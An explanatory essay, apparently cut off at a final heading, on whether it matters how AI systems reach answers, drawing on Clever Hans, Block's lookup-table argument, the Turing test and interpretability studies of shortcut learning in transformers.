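# Does it matter how an AI system reaches an answer if its outputs look like reasoning?

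## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. Around 1904, his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, showed him in Berlin, where Hans answered questions by tapping the ground with a hoof. His case is now a standard illustration of a problem in artificial intelligence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text that reads like careful reasoning, and their answers are often right. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026. People disagree about whether it matters how such a system reaches its answers if the answers are good.

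The horse's admirers had reasons for their belief. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes what visitors saw. When asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. For the factors of 28 he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He spelled words with the help of a numbered table of letters, gave the dates of weekdays and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Von Osten charged no fee, and Hans answered other people too, which made a trick seem unlikely. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Hans often tapped nonsense when the questioner did not know the answer, but his friends said that he sensed the man's ignorance and lost respect for him.

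Pfungst tested that explanation. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did, so that Hans's tiredness or mood could not explain the difference. With numbers printed on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men knew the result, he got 29 of 31. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not, which showed that he relied on sight.

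The cue was a movement of the head. After posing a problem, a questioner would bend forward slightly, and Hans would begin to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly and involuntarily, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he told Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note without having asked a question.

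This mechanism determined when the horse would fail. Hans needed to see the head of a questioner who knew the answer, so his answers grew less accurate toward evening. When the questioner's head jerked a moment late or early, his count came out one too high or one too low, which looked like a slip in arithmetic. Asking harder questions, or more of them, would not have revealed the mechanism as long as the questioners knew the answers, because the same cue worked for fractions, dates and chords.

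Several terms help in discussing Hans's case. *Behaviour* is what a system outputs for each input, including inputs it has not yet received. *Mechanism* is the internal computation that turns an input into an output. *Familiar* inputs resemble those on which people trained or tested the system, and *unfamiliar* inputs differ from them systematically (the technical terms are "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution"). *Generalisation* means continuing to answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on familiar inputs but relies on something other than what the task is about. For addition, "stop when the head goes up" is a shortcut.

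The case of Hans the horse also separates three questions that people tend to confuse. The first is what the system can do. Hans could not add, count or read, but he could detect movements so slight that spectators who had learned what to look for still said they saw nothing. The second is when to trust a given answer. When von Osten asked the question in daylight, Hans's count was nearly always right, so a bystander who did not know the sum could have relied on it without knowing how Hans produced it. The third is whether success will carry over to unfamiliar inputs. The bystander could not judge this from Hans's record of right answers, because they all came from the conditions that made the shortcut work.

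Pfungst worked out the mechanism from the horse's behaviour alone, by choosing inputs on which a horse that could add would respond differently from one that watched heads. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that edge cases and patterns of breakdown can be signatures of a particular algorithm, and they call the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches "at best, misleading". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell drew a similar lesson from Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. She wants AI researchers to design control experiments that test for other strategies that could produce the same right answers, a step she says they largely skip.

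But such experiments are easy to get wrong. In an earlier round with smaller blinders, Pfungst classed 39 of 108 trials as undecided because Hans might have peered over the edge, and Hans was right in 72% of those 39. Anyone who counted them as blind trials, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse did not need to see. Pfungst could also check the horse's senses one at a time, whereas a language model has no such short list of possible cues, and a behavioural test can catch only the shortcuts that someone has thought to test for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, adds that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

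### Three positions

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a debate between people who credit language models with human-like capacities and people who see shallow pattern matching. There are three main positions on the narrower question of how much the process behind an answer matters.

One position is that good outputs are enough. It goes back at least to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by its conversation. Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend an ambitious version in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from plain observations, such as a model answering questions and making suggestions, and conclude that it has understanding, beliefs and intentions. They reject arguments that go from low-level computational details to the conclusion that the system is "just" this or that. Everyday practice supports the position, since people rely on accountants and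 surgeons without inspecting their brains. And if a system were right on every possible input, there would be no errors to predict from its mechanism. In practice, however, tests cover only a sample of possible inputs.

The opposing position is that the value of an output depends on the process that produced it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) argues that a correct final answer is weak evidence of reasoning, because memory or loose association can also produce it. The paper compares a hypothetical model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some kind with another that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to work out the fourth problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern to solve the 10,001st, but both answers receive the same benchmark score. The paper therefore argues for grading the intermediate steps as well. A defender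 of outputs can reply that practised humans also answer from familiarity and that the 10,001st answer is no less correct for it, which holds as long as the next problem is of the same kind.

Another possible answer is that it depends on the use. Williams and colleagues hold that no single level of explanation is right for every purpose. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need a different account from someone who wants to detect deception. Barez and colleagues are more specific about when to look inside a model. Behavioural tests are fast, require few resources and suit routine screening. In their view, internal evidence becomes necessary when a developer must rule out a hidden aim or a dangerous capability, or must guarantee something about inputs beyond the tested range. "It depends" is useful only if it specifies which uses require internal evidence, and people can disagree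 about which ones do.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which an automatic procedure tunes so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of writing. Engineers specify this procedure but not the methods that the model ends up with, so researchers have to investigate even how a model adds two numbers.

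Most current language models are *transformers*, a design in which each token starts out as a long list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the result at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the running list instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer turns the list *h* into *h″* in two steps:

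*h′* = *h* + Attn(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The list that comes out of the last layer is therefore the sum of the starting numbers and whatever each component added along the way. This makes transformers easier to analyze, because a researcher can examine what a single component added.

The number of layers is fixed, so a single run allows only a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question. Nwadike and colleagues point out that this is a poor fit for search, where each step depends on what the previous one found and nobody can say beforehand how many steps it will take. The model can get around this limit by writing a partial result into the text, which the next run takes as input. In an idealised analysis they cite, a transformer that may write *t* tokens before answering can simulate any computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical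 model of a computer.

Text of this sort, set out as steps before the final answer, is a *chain of thought*. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write one before answering. Quanta Magazine defines reasoning as arriving at a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other, and a chain of thought looks like that on the page. Writing it can also help the model reach the answer, as the argument about fixed layers implies. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it also correctly reports what produced the answer, and researchers dispute how often this is the case.

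### Levels of explanation and tools for looking inside

"How does it work?" can be answered in different ways, which are usually sorted using a scheme from the vision researcher David Marr. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Marr held in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires analysing it at three levels. The *computational* level covers what problem the system solves and why. The *algorithmic* level covers the procedure it uses and how it represents the problem. The *implementation* level covers how the system is physically realised. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the examples of Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, and a person sorting index cards by hand.

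One person can sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one after another, while someone else multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. The algorithms differ, but they agree on this sum and every other sum of the same form, so a user who cares only about correctness can ignore the difference. Hans's rule, however, agrees with addition only while Hans can see a questioner who knows the answer. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which of these cases a given model resembles, and correct answers to familiar questions are consistent with both.

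The computational level is a firm starting point for studying language models because their training objective, next-token prediction, is known. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reasoning from that objective to the less well understood behaviour of the trained system. However, knowing the objective is not enough to tell which procedure training produced. *Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal activity (the numbers passing through its layers during a run) to find out how it computes its outputs. Its four tools differ in what they can show.

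A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it.

Researchers test for use with an *intervention*, in which they change or remove part of the internal activity and see how the output changes. Removal is called ablation. In activation patching, they copy activity from a run on one input into a run on another. Pfungst's experiments applied the same logic from the outside, using blinders to remove the cue and deliberate head movements to restore it. An intervention can show that a component affects the output. It can also mislead, because other components sometimes compensate for the one removed, and a change that steers one model may do nothing in another.

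A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on one task. To find one, researchers collect prompts that require the task, such as "Anna and Paul went out, and Paul gave the keys to", where the natural next word is "Anna". They look for a small set of components that reproduces the full model's performance on those prompts. If they find one, it shows how the model can do the task on inputs of this kind. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may capture only part of the underlying computation, and that it is hard to show that the components found are sufficient or that no other circuit would fit as well.

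An *attribution graph* describes a model's computation on a single prompt. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers first break the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a place name or the last digit of a number. The graph then shows which features influenced each other and the output. It is the closest thing available to a record of how a model reached a particular answer, but it usually covers only one token. Summarising the computation behind a long chain of thought, which may run to thousands of tokens, is still difficult. All four tools also require access to a model's internal activity, which the companies that sell the leading models do not generally give to outsiders.

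## A lookup table that holds a conversation

Pfungst could expose Clever Hans because the horse gave wrong answers when nobody present knew the right ones. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that has no such failures, because it replies sensibly to anything anyone types. Block argued that it still has no intelligence. He was attacking Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by its conversation.

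### Turing's test

As Rapaport (2026) recalls in *Has AI Succeeded?*, Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he proposed replacing it with a game. In the first version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. Turing then gave the man's part to a computer and asked whether it could play satisfactorily against another person. In a BBC discussion in 1952, he added that a jury should judge many times and sometimes face a real human, so that it could not simply answer "machine" every time. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, points out that Turing took passing to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might fail if its style gave it away.

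The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that nobody can check the inner states of other people either. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) objects that the cases differ. When another person reports pain, we also know that they have a nervous system, learned the word by being hurt, and share our evolutionary history. With a machine, we have to infer its inner states from its behaviour alone. This was a fair description in 1950, but researchers can now record and alter a language model's internal activity far more completely than a person's.

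People disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test. Rapaport thinks there are many Turing tests rather than one, and that the result depends on the judge. A member of the public having a friendly conversation may treat a model as intelligent without thinking about it, while an expert who probes for weaknesses may find them. Block's argument does not depend on whether language models have passed, because his machine would satisfy every judge.

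### Block's machine

Block begins *Psychologism and Behaviorism* by strengthening the view he wants to refute. He removes the human judge, because people are too easy to fool. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, looked for key words such as "father" and returned stock replies such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

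Block replaces the judge with a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible series of verbal replies to any series of remarks, including remarks that the questioner could have made but did not. He writes "capacity" so that a paralysed person, or someone who chooses to play dumb, still counts as intelligent. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

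Block rejects this definition and defends what he calls *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Two systems could then behave identically, even on inputs that neither will ever receive, while one is fully intelligent and the other not at all. To prove this, Block needs only one example of a system that behaves perfectly but has no intelligence.

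Block imagines every exchange that two people could type in an hour, taking turns one sentence at a time. Because English has a finite number of words, the number of these exchanges is also finite. Most of them are nonsense. A very large, well-funded team picks out the ones in which everything the second speaker says makes sense, and records them on tape. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write down what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

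The questioner types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The questioner responds with C. The machine then finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up. In another version, the team builds a branching tree, with one reply for each possible opening remark, one for each possible response to that reply, and so on. In both versions the machine only matches strings of letters and never works out what to say.

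The machine meets the definition, since it has a sensible reply to everything. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it there. Block compares the machine to a man named Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

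Block rejects the objection that every computer program displays only the intelligence of its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, it would produce replies that nobody had thought of beforehand, and the intelligence would be its own. He says in a note that the lookup-table machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary. Its lack of intelligence therefore doesn't depend on its replies having been copied from people.

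Block accepts that a system could be intelligent without working like a human brain. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology is very different from ours. He says that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument rules out only one kind of process, so it gives little help with real systems that are neither tables nor brains. Block says that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, but admits that he cannot say much about what this richness is.

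The table's lack of intelligence would make no difference to a user during the first hour. Every reply would be as sensible as Aunt Bertha's, and someone who wanted her advice could rely on it. The mechanism would matter when the tape ran out at the end of the hour. Anyone who knew about the tape could predict this failure to the minute, but nothing in the conversation would warn the user. Block replies to critics of this time limit that people also have one, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

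### Could the table exist?

The table would be enormous. Suppose that the vocabulary has 10,000 words and that a conversation is 100 words long, which is less than a minute of speech. There are 10,000 possibilities for the first word, 10,000 for the second, and so on, so the number of strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need the atoms of 10³²⁰ universes. A table with one entry per atom would cover conversations of only 20 words, because (10⁴)²⁰ is 10⁸⁰.

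The tree version of the table is smaller because the programmers write only one reply to each remark, so only the questioner's words multiply the number of branches. If the questioner contributes half of the 100 words, 10²⁰⁰ branches remain. Block also suggests using Basic English, which has 850 words and reduces the number to about 10¹⁴⁶. If we assume instead that only ten words make sense at each point, the tree has 10⁵⁰ branches. That is fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the tree exceeds that number once the conversation passes 160 words. Block concedes that such methods only postpone the combinatorial explosion. He estimates that an hour-long test, with 100 sentences of 20 words each, would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

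Several writers have used these numbers to defend Turing. Daniel Dennett, who called the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" in 1985, had raised the issue with Block at a conference in 1978. He proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids exponential explosion, in which every extra remark multiplies the work. That definition excludes the table but not people, who hold long conversations with a brain that fits inside a skull. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) similarly concludes that the human mind is not a table, since people can pass the test and no real table could.

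Shieber grants that Block is right in principle but asks how much this matters in practice. He borrows the idea of an *interactive proof* from theoretical computer science, in which one party convinces another by answering questions it could not foresee. A party without the required ability has only a tiny chance of passing, so the proof gives statistical evidence rather than logical certainty. In the example above, a machine with one entry per atom would cover 10⁸⁰ of 10²⁰⁰ branches, or one in 10¹²⁰. A judge who chose words at random would almost certainly leave the recorded branches at once.

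Real judges do not choose at random, and a machine could store the most likely conversations first, so the test has to be long and the questions hard to predict. To work out how long, Shieber (2014), in *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, derives the longest test that a memorising machine could support from physical quantities such as the radius of its storage and how densely it can pack information.

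In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson uses the same numbers to argue against people who think that no computer could ever pass. A finite table would pass, so they cannot say that passing is impossible for a program. They would have to say that every program that passes is about as inefficient as the table, with running time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test. The size of one very inefficient program does not establish such a strong claim about all possible programs.

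If no table could fit, a system that passes a long and unpredictable test must use some compact method that covers many inputs at once. A language model with billions of parameters is far too small to store a reply to every possible conversation, so it cannot be Block's machine. When models add numbers, for example, they use neither a table of sums nor the method children learn at school.

But a compact method can still be a bad one, as Hans's rule was, though it was much shorter than any table. The argument from size also depends on the range of possible questions, which is small in many tests of AI. A fixed exam with 1,000 questions needs a table of only 1,000 entries, and any language model has room for that. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that a model isn't reciting throughout a long and unusual conversation, but it does almost nothing to rule out that the model memorised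 the answers to a published exam.

### What the size of the table leaves standing

Block answers the objection by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity would be intelligent, including things that physics does not allow. One imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such a definition, although it would not help predict what the next chatbot will be like.

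He also argues that Dennett's amendment amounts to accepting psychologism, because requiring a system to avoid exponential explosion sets a condition on how it produces its replies. The condition is hard to state. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to pass the test, a cleverly compressed table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because some human thinking may also work only on problems that are small enough.

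A critic can still question Block's intuition about the toaster. It is strongest for the table, because the table's processing is so simple, and weaker for other machines. Block also imagines a computer that works out what a person would say by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body, and another that simulates the person's neurons. He suggests that these are "arguably" unintelligent too, but their processing is complex, so the reason he gave for the table does not apply to them. Shieber reports that Block later said this part of the paper went too far.

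Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects an earlier step in the argument. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this and its internal process is irrelevant. He thinks the example even supports a version of behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology is about what people and animals do. He cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there might be chaos inside.

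Block's machine does have one visible gap of this sort. It cannot discuss this morning's news, because the team finished the tape before the conversation started. Block replies that an intelligent person might not know the news either, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has been out of touch for 25 years. He then extends the table to a robot. Sense organs can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a finite time, so a big enough table could in principle list a suitable movement for every sequence of sights and sounds.

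If that extension works, no output could reveal that the robot runs on a lookup table, so a critic who still wants to appeal to behaviour has to count more than outputs as behaviour. That might include how a speaker came to use words, or how those words relate to the things around the speaker. Block and such a critic then disagree partly about where behaviour ends and process begins. If behaviour means only outputs, Block's conclusion holds for anyone who agrees that the table is unintelligent.

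### The same dispute about language models

Konigsberg argues that AI researchers have repeated a mistake from the history of psychology. From 1913 until the late 1950s, many psychologists accepted only observable behaviour as evidence and refused to theorise about the internal processes behind it. Konigsberg thinks AI evaluation works the same way when it scores final answers. The claim "GPT-4 achieves 86% on MMLU" describes performance on a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, while "GPT-4 demonstrates broad language understanding" is a claim about what sort of system produced the score and needs separate evidence. As Nwadike and colleagues also argue, a correct answer does not show whether the system worked it out or remembered it.

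Psychologists have found evidence of how people reach answers without looking inside the brain. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object from different angles. The time people took rose linearly with the angle between the two drawings, by about one second for every 60 degrees. This suggested that they were turning one of the objects in their minds, which a record of right and wrong answers would not have shown.

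The example supports Konigsberg's demand for evidence about process, but it counts against his stronger claim that better behavioural tests could never supply it. An observer can measure response times from outside, and a well-chosen set of answers and timings is compatible with fewer mechanisms than a single answer is. Konigsberg himself recommends altering the inputs and seeing which changes make a system fail, as Pfungst did with Hans. Tests of answers are bound to fail only in a case like Block's, where two systems agree on every possible input.

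Language models raise a further problem that did not arise for Martians. Companies train them on human writing and then on the preferences of human raters, who favour answers that seem thoughtful and intelligent. Konigsberg calls this circular: the training aims at the very appearance that the test takes as evidence. The point can be put in terms of probabilities. How much an output should raise our confidence that a system has a mind depends on the ratio

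P(output | mind) / P(output | no mind)

If a parrot-like system would produce the same output almost as often as one that reasons, the output is almost no evidence of reasoning. Training on human text makes a parrot-like system more likely to produce anything that people commonly write, such as "I see what you mean" or a description of grief. It does much less to make such a system solve a new problem, because nobody has written down a solution for it to imitate. So the possibility of imitation weakens the evidence from human-like style more than the evidence from what a model can do.

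Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and compare two theories of what that requires. According to *interpretationism*, which they associate with Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, and its internal states are not directly relevant. According to *representationalism*, which they associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing the system's behaviour.

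An interpretationist who considers only behaviour has to credit Block's machine with beliefs, because Aunt Bertha's beliefs would explain its replies very well. A representationalist can refuse to, because even if the tape contains the sentence "Paris is in France" a trillion times, the machine has no single state about Paris that it draws on from one conversation to the next.

Goldstein and Levinstein find that language models do have internal states of this kind. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the contents of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to correspond to a different position, the model's predicted moves changed too. In another experiment, they trained the model on games from three of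 the four possible opening moves, and it did equally well on games that began with the fourth, which a table of the training games would not have contained. However, Goldstein and Levinstein also note evidence that the model uses thousands of narrow rules to predict a move from the position.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion about whether language models have beliefs and desires. Models that write and debug software over many steps act as if they had plans. But their aims come from the user's instructions, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what they do, which makes it hard to say what they want. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own desires, or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the matter sooner, since researchers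 have "perfect internal access" to language models, but researchers still have to find out what the internal activity represents.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that current tools can identify a model's beliefs. Suppose that a probe finds a state that is active when a model treats a statement as true. The state could be a belief, or it could be what philosophers call *acceptance*, which means relying on something for a practical purpose. An engineer who doubts that a bridge will ever carry 40 tonnes may still accept that figure when she designs it. Belief and acceptance both guide action, so even an intervention showing that the state affects the model's behavior would not reveal which one it is. The difference is that the engineer's acceptance changes with the stakes, while her belief changes with the evidence. To find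 out which one a model has, researchers have to vary both and observe what the model does.

Probes can also detect something other than what their makers intended. One team trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones, using only affirmative sentences. Other researchers found that it did not work on sentences containing "not". Friedman and Duede acknowledge that later work on larger models overcame many of these problems, but add that a probe for truth might still be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as what most experts believe.

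They therefore want researchers to study behaviour across many contexts first, and to use the results to decide what to look for inside. They model this approach on a case from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field, and scientists studied the fish's responses by applying electrical signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, the scientists realised that whole-body signals resemble messages from other fish, whereas prey produce signals that affect only a small area. When they applied signals to a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

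For a language model, the contexts are mainly conversations. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They describe an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices had shifted. Anyone who relies on a model through a long conversation can use this result without deciding whether the model believes anything.

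This argument is easy to overstate. Friedman and Duede do not say that behaviour can replace internal evidence, and most of their objections concern particular tools that may improve. They also accept that their own method has a serious limit, because a model's behaviour in one context may not carry over to another.

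## Models with the same score that learned different rules

Block imagined two systems that agree on every possible input, but real models with the same test score can disagree on inputs outside the test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of one small component and in the order of the training examples. On sentences like those in training, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. A model that scores 0% judges that the second sentence follows in every such pair, as it would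 if it answered "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes training as underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently in use. Newer and larger models have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition system with about 2 billion parameters six times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. On recordings that resembled the training data, the six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On recordings from another collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that had done best on the familiar recordings did worst.

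In both studies, the differences appeared only on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could predict such differences from a model's internal activity on familiar inputs alone.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to answer yes or no to strings of opening and closing brackets. Let *o*(*j*) be the number of opening brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string, and *c*(*j*) the number of closing ones. Under the *equal-count* rule, the answer for a string of length *n* is yes if

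*o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

Under the *nesting* rule, the answer is yes if this holds and also

*o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every position *j* from 1 to *n*

The extra condition means that the string never closes a bracket before opening it.

| String | *o*(*j*) − *c*(*j*) at each position | Equal counts? | Properly nested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | no | no |
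| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | yes | no |

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `(()(`, so a model could classify all of them correctly with either rule. The rules give different answers for strings such as `))((`, which has two brackets of each kind but closes two before opening any. Li and colleagues held out 1,000 such strings, up to 40 brackets long, as unfamiliar inputs. They scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a model that follows it perfectly gets 100% and one that follows the equal-count rule gets 0%. The training data doesn't determine which rule is right, so a score of 0% doesn't make a model wrong, and counting is a shortcut only if the person training the model wanted it to learn nesting.

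The researchers trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a setting that pushes a model's parameters towards zero during training. They trained 15 models for each of the 18 combinations, using five random sets of starting parameters and three random orderings of the training strings. All 270 models scored at least 99% on new strings of the same kind as those they had trained on.

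Scores on the unfamiliar strings ran from 0% to 100%. Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, and 61 of them had only one layer. Twenty-eight models scored at least 90%, all of them with two or three layers, but only three rejected all 1,000 strings. When Li and colleagues mapped the models by how similarly they answered, one cluster followed the equal-count rule and another the nesting rule. They take this as support for the idea that a model either follows a rule or does not, with no continuum between, although many of the deeper models gave mixed answers. Among models with identical settings, chance differences in the starting parameters or the order of training strings could change the score by more than 90 percentage points.

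Another cluster, which was harder to foresee, consisted of eighteen one-layer models that answered yes to any unfamiliar string beginning with an opening bracket and no to the rest. On familiar strings, this heuristic would be right about 75% of the time. It gets every "yes" string right, since a nested string has to start with an opening bracket, but only half of the "no" strings. These models scored 99% or more on familiar strings, so they cannot have relied on the heuristic there.

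Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the models learned to override it only on familiar strings. Many one-layer models seemed to use it at some stage of training, but it remained at the end only in models trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts a model no longer needs. If they are right, a model can contain a heuristic that has no visible effect on familiar inputs but determines its answers on unfamiliar ones.

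### Predicting the rule from attention

The attention part of each layer consists of several *heads*. At each position, a head assigns weights to the positions up to that point, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. The bracket models produced their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights each head assigned at that marker.

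A model that follows the nesting rule, unlike one that compares totals, has to detect whether the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones. Li and colleagues therefore looked for heads whose weights separated the positions that break the condition *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) from those that satisfy it. In `))((`, the first three positions break it and the fourth satisfies it. They called a head *hierarchical* if some threshold cleanly separated the two groups on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

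Models with a hierarchical head usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50%. But only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had one, so the method missed the rest. None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

However, the training settings alone (depth, number of heads and weight decay) identified nesting models better than the hierarchical heads did. Li and colleagues measured how often each method would rank a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where guessing gives 50%. The settings reached 95% and the heads 85%. But for models trained with a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen before, the heads reached 73% and the settings only 54%. Looking inside the models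 was therefore most useful when the outcomes of similar models were unknown.

### A pattern that predicts a rule and works against it

Most hierarchical heads were one of two types. *Violation-detecting* heads always put more weight on the positions that break the nesting condition. *Sign-matching* heads do so only if the last position also breaks it, and otherwise weight the positions that satisfy it more heavily. Models with either type tended to follow the nesting rule.

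Li and colleagues tested whether the rule depended on these patterns by forcing every attention head to spread its weight evenly. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if those heads helped carry it out. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so their attention pattern had been working against the rule it predicted. Similarly, large brakes are a good sign that a car is fast, although they slow it down. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning to nest, or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

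The reversal depends on how the heads are classified. Li and colleagues found it when they classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, where a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to favouring violations. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only information a forecaster would have, levelling the attention tended to reduce nesting for both types. The patterns behind the actual forecasts therefore conflicted with the rule less than the most striking result suggests.

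Levelling the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, perhaps because other parts of the model compensated. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered, but the effect on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* describes a related problem with replacing a model with a simplified version that is easier to understand. The simplified version generally matches the original less well on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

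### Does only causal evidence count?

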